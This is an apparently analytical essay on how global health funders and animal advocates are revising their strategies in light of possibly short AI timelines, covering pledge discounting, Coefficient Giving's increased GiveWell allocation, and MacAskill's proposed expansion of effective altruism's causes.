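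Political institutions could become locked in. AI makes surveillance cheaper, so a government may find it easier to suppress dissent than to provide good services. Automation could also make rulers less dependent on a productive workforce, and that dependence has historically given citizens some bargaining power. If both happen, reforms that are difficult now could become nearly impossible, so a short timeline would make them more urgent.

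In a typical farm animal welfare pledge, a company commits to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, doubt that McDonald's would keep such a pledge in a radically transformed economy, even if the company, eggs and cages still existed. A cost-effectiveness analysis of Anima International's campaigns in Poland estimated that pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West get nine years when they assume a 10% chance each year that the pledges stop mattering. They don't strongly endorse the 10% figure, but they feel fairly strongly that advocates should apply some discount of this kind.

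The pledge's deadline then matters a lot. At 10% a year, a change that takes effect in four years is worth 66% as much as the same change made now. At 30% a year, roughly the low end of the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, it is worth 24%. This discounting is probably too harsh, because farms would not stop keeping hens as soon as an AI could do all office work.

Alternative proteins raise the opposite worry, that AI will make today's research unnecessary. AI might design cheap cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Rethink Priorities' team first expected the factories to take years to build. A commenter replied that investors could build many plants in parallel, perhaps within a couple of years of a good design. The team agreed that factory capacity was a weak objection and said laws and public attitudes were more serious barriers. On that view, a charity should seek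 permission to sell cultured meat and persuade people to eat it, and leave more of the biology to AI.

### What health funders have changed

Coefficient Giving has given AI timelines as a reason for spending faster on global health. In July 2026, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It did so mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, and it wants to fund good projects before they become crowded and help charities grow enough to use the later money. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for health aid, so a fixed pot of money does more good if spent sooner. Coefficient Giving's leaders do not all have the same timelines.

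An unsafe transition could also favor spending sooner, since money saved for 2040 may help nobody after a catastrophe. The case for spending sooner is weaker if AI makes rich countries richer while closing off poor countries' routes to growth. Poor countries could then need aid more in 2035 than they do today, and a dollar saved might do more good than one spent now. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the full version of Mousa's call, includes this scenario among the futures applicants might prepare for.

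The call offers $10–30 million, or 1–3% of the allocation to GiveWell. It acknowledges that the vast majority of Coefficient Giving's work on health, science and growth is not focused on transformative AI. It suggests projects such as tracking AI's effects on outsourcing jobs and studying how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. The amount seems reasonable for a first attempt, because nobody yet knows which preparations are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and nets and vaccines can save lives this year whether or not funders have a theory of AI. The July announcement does not discuss farm animals, which Coefficient Giving also funds work on.

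GiveWell does not appear to have published a position on AI timelines. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes the organization's growth to a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, cuts to foreign aid and a lower bar for cost-effectiveness, and does not mention AI. After a webinar in December 2025, GiveWell's researchers answered questions about an uncertain future in *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, but the uncertainty was about what governments and other funders would do. GiveWell has written about AI as a research tool. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) found that AI could produce moderately useful criticism of a report with about 75 minutes of human work.

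GiveWell's spending fits short timelines better than its silence about them might suggest, since much of the money pays for direct delivery of health programmes. But GiveWell has also expanded its research team from 38 to 79 people in two years, and is preparing to direct several billion dollars a year. The value of that preparation depends on how long poor countries will need this kind of help. GiveWell may have good reasons to expect decades of need, and donors would benefit if it published them.

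In the discussion of *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a GiveWell employee said, in a personal capacity, that growing worry about transformative AI had made them more interested in having an impact quickly. Their own global health donations had gone to a programme that starts new charities, which is a slower way to have an impact. That choice can still make sense if a new charity is likely enough to do far more good than an established one, but the donor has to make that comparison explicitly.

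### What animal advocates propose

Animal advocates have written more about changing their whole strategy. After a two-day review, Lizka and West tentatively concluded that radical changes were not yet justified. They favored building flexible capacity, such as skills and money that advocates could redirect later, and raising funds from people who had invested in AI. By January 2026, Kankyoku was arguing in *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI* that the movement's goals and strategies rested on assumptions that no longer held. One was that funding would remain scarce, at about $300 million a year worldwide.

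*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, August 2025) set out the main options. Compassion in Machine Learning was already creating training data to make AI more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures was already working on tests of how models regard them. Both groups are small and specialised, so their work is not evidence that the large animal charities have changed course.

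The same four responses are open to a health charity or any other organisation whose cause is not AI.

| Response | What would make it right |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | AI arrives late, or changes the problem little, or the organisation is unusually good at work for late arrival |
| Favour quick benefits | AI may arrive soon, and nobody can predict what will help afterwards |
| Shape how AI treats the cause | Some choices made now will last, and we can tell whether they will do good |
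| Move staff to AI work | AI matters more than anything else the organisation could work on, and its staff would be good at it |

*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* answers three arguments for dropping every cause except AI. The first is that a well-behaved AI will solve the other problems. The paper replies that five years of progress before then is still worth having, and that technology won't by itself remove political opposition. The second is that nothing else matters if AI kills everyone, but someone who puts that risk at 10% should still care about the other 90% of futures. The third is that other work should wait until the changes from AI are over, but by then the experts may have left the field.

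The team also recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the end of the century would see human life ended, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and older work on diplomacy and conventional weapons remained useful.

One of the paper's weaker arguments is that if we have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best bet. They cancel out only if AI is about as likely to add value as to remove it. If AI is equally likely to make a project useless or leave it unchanged, the project's expected value falls by half.

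Several commenters accepted that much of the older work would remain valuable but objected that AI work would be far more valuable. The team had deliberately not compared the two. A malaria researcher can conclude from its argument that her work is not pointless, but not that she would do less good elsewhere. Another commenter suggested that AI might remove 50–90% of other work's value. The team answered that AI could also raise a project's value. For example, if AI made biological weapons easier to design, controls on their ingredients would become more important.

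Harris regards favouring quick benefits as a valid response for people who think they can't influence what happens after transformative AI. This approach rules out many corporate campaigns, which take three to five years to make a difference. Helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter methods can be faster. But Harris is less optimistic about favouring quick benefits than about any other option except ignoring AI, because abolishing factory farming before transformative AI arrives might affect the long-term future far more than reducing suffering over the next few years. People who care just as much about the distant future would reach the opposite conclusion if they thought nobody could predict it.

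*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI* warns that early AGI could adopt the common view of animals as resources and build it into new technology and laws. It proposes that animal advocates try, by 2030, to align advanced AI and the people who control it with animals' interests.

Lizka and West have mixed feelings about trying to make AI friendlier to animals. Developers may train future models quite differently, and competition could matter more than any AI's values, much as economic pressure now makes cruelty-free farms hard to run. The attempt could even backfire. Without a specific reason to expect a lasting and beneficial effect, they would count the effect after the transition as roughly zero. Laws might provide such a reason. For example, the US government buys surplus farm products, and Lizka and West worry that similar rules could keep factory farming going even if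 nobody wanted the meat.

Advocates also disagree about whether animal farming would survive advanced AI. *The future will be weirder than that* sees no plausible future with both transformative AI and factory farms. Lizka and West similarly expect few farmed animals after the transition, and suggest that long-term work should focus mostly on wild ones. In March 2026, the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* asked readers whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. A reader of *AGI & Animals* (2026) saw a small majority for "no" in the final vote, with a great deal of uncertainty. Advocates who don't know whether factory farming will exist in 2040 should be wary of plans that would help farmed animals only then.

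**Moving staff.** Harris has moved from animal advocacy towards AI safety, AI welfare and general movement building. Someone who has run campaigns against egg companies may be able to run them against AI companies, but not every campaigner would make a good AI researcher. A charity that sends away its best people may also be unable to return to its old cause if AI takes longer than expected. Moving only the employees who have an unusually good opportunity in AI makes more sense than moving everyone.

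### MacAskill's wider list

A whole movement faces a different choice because it can add causes without closing the old ones. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wanted effective altruism to take on the broad task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. He rejected views he had encountered that the movement should fade away now that AI safety has its own institutions, or that it should return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

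His list keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and pandemic prevention. It adds, among other things, the character and welfare of AIs, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy and space governance. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He also thought the list should influence work on older causes, for example by having development specialists consider how the transition could benefit the poorest people. Coefficient Giving now funds some of that work through a call for proposals.

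In October 2025 he expected typical members of student groups to start contributing to AI safety in 2028 at the earliest, which may be too late for technical research. Many of the newer causes would still matter after the crucial decisions about alignment, so these students could prepare to work on them instead. Those causes also matter comparatively more if AI takes longer. He conceded that this argument was not yet decisive and that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom.

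He also thought that improving the movement's ideas and habits was more valuable than making it larger, partly because recruitment takes years to produce results. The Centre for Effective Altruism, by contrast, has made growth a central part of its strategy. MacAskill supports the Centre's focus on general principles but worries that people can use that focus as an excuse to keep the same causes.

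Nick Laing wrote the most detailed defence of the existing work among the replies. He agreed with much of this but objected to judging the movement by its new ideas. He pointed to GiveWell raising $310 million in a year from donors other than its largest funder, progress against factory farming and lead poisoning, and new charities with budgets of several million dollars. Ideas often take years to produce results, and most of the world's largest charities are over 50 years old. He was wary of encouraging people to leave a cause just when their experience had become valuable.

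MacAskill answered that the movement should try to do the most good it can, not just a lot of good. He expects more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, and would be very surprised if the best priorities stayed the same throughout. But he didn't want the movement to work only on AI, partly because AI better than humans may not arrive within ten years.

Laing's objection is strongest for people who already have expertise, and MacAskill's argument for those who have yet to choose a career. A nurse who has spent fifteen years running vaccination campaigns in Uganda would give up much more to study space governance than a first-year student, who could still choose global health after looking at both. The newer causes also have few organisations that could employ anyone, so MacAskill expects most people interested in them to do something else for now and move later.
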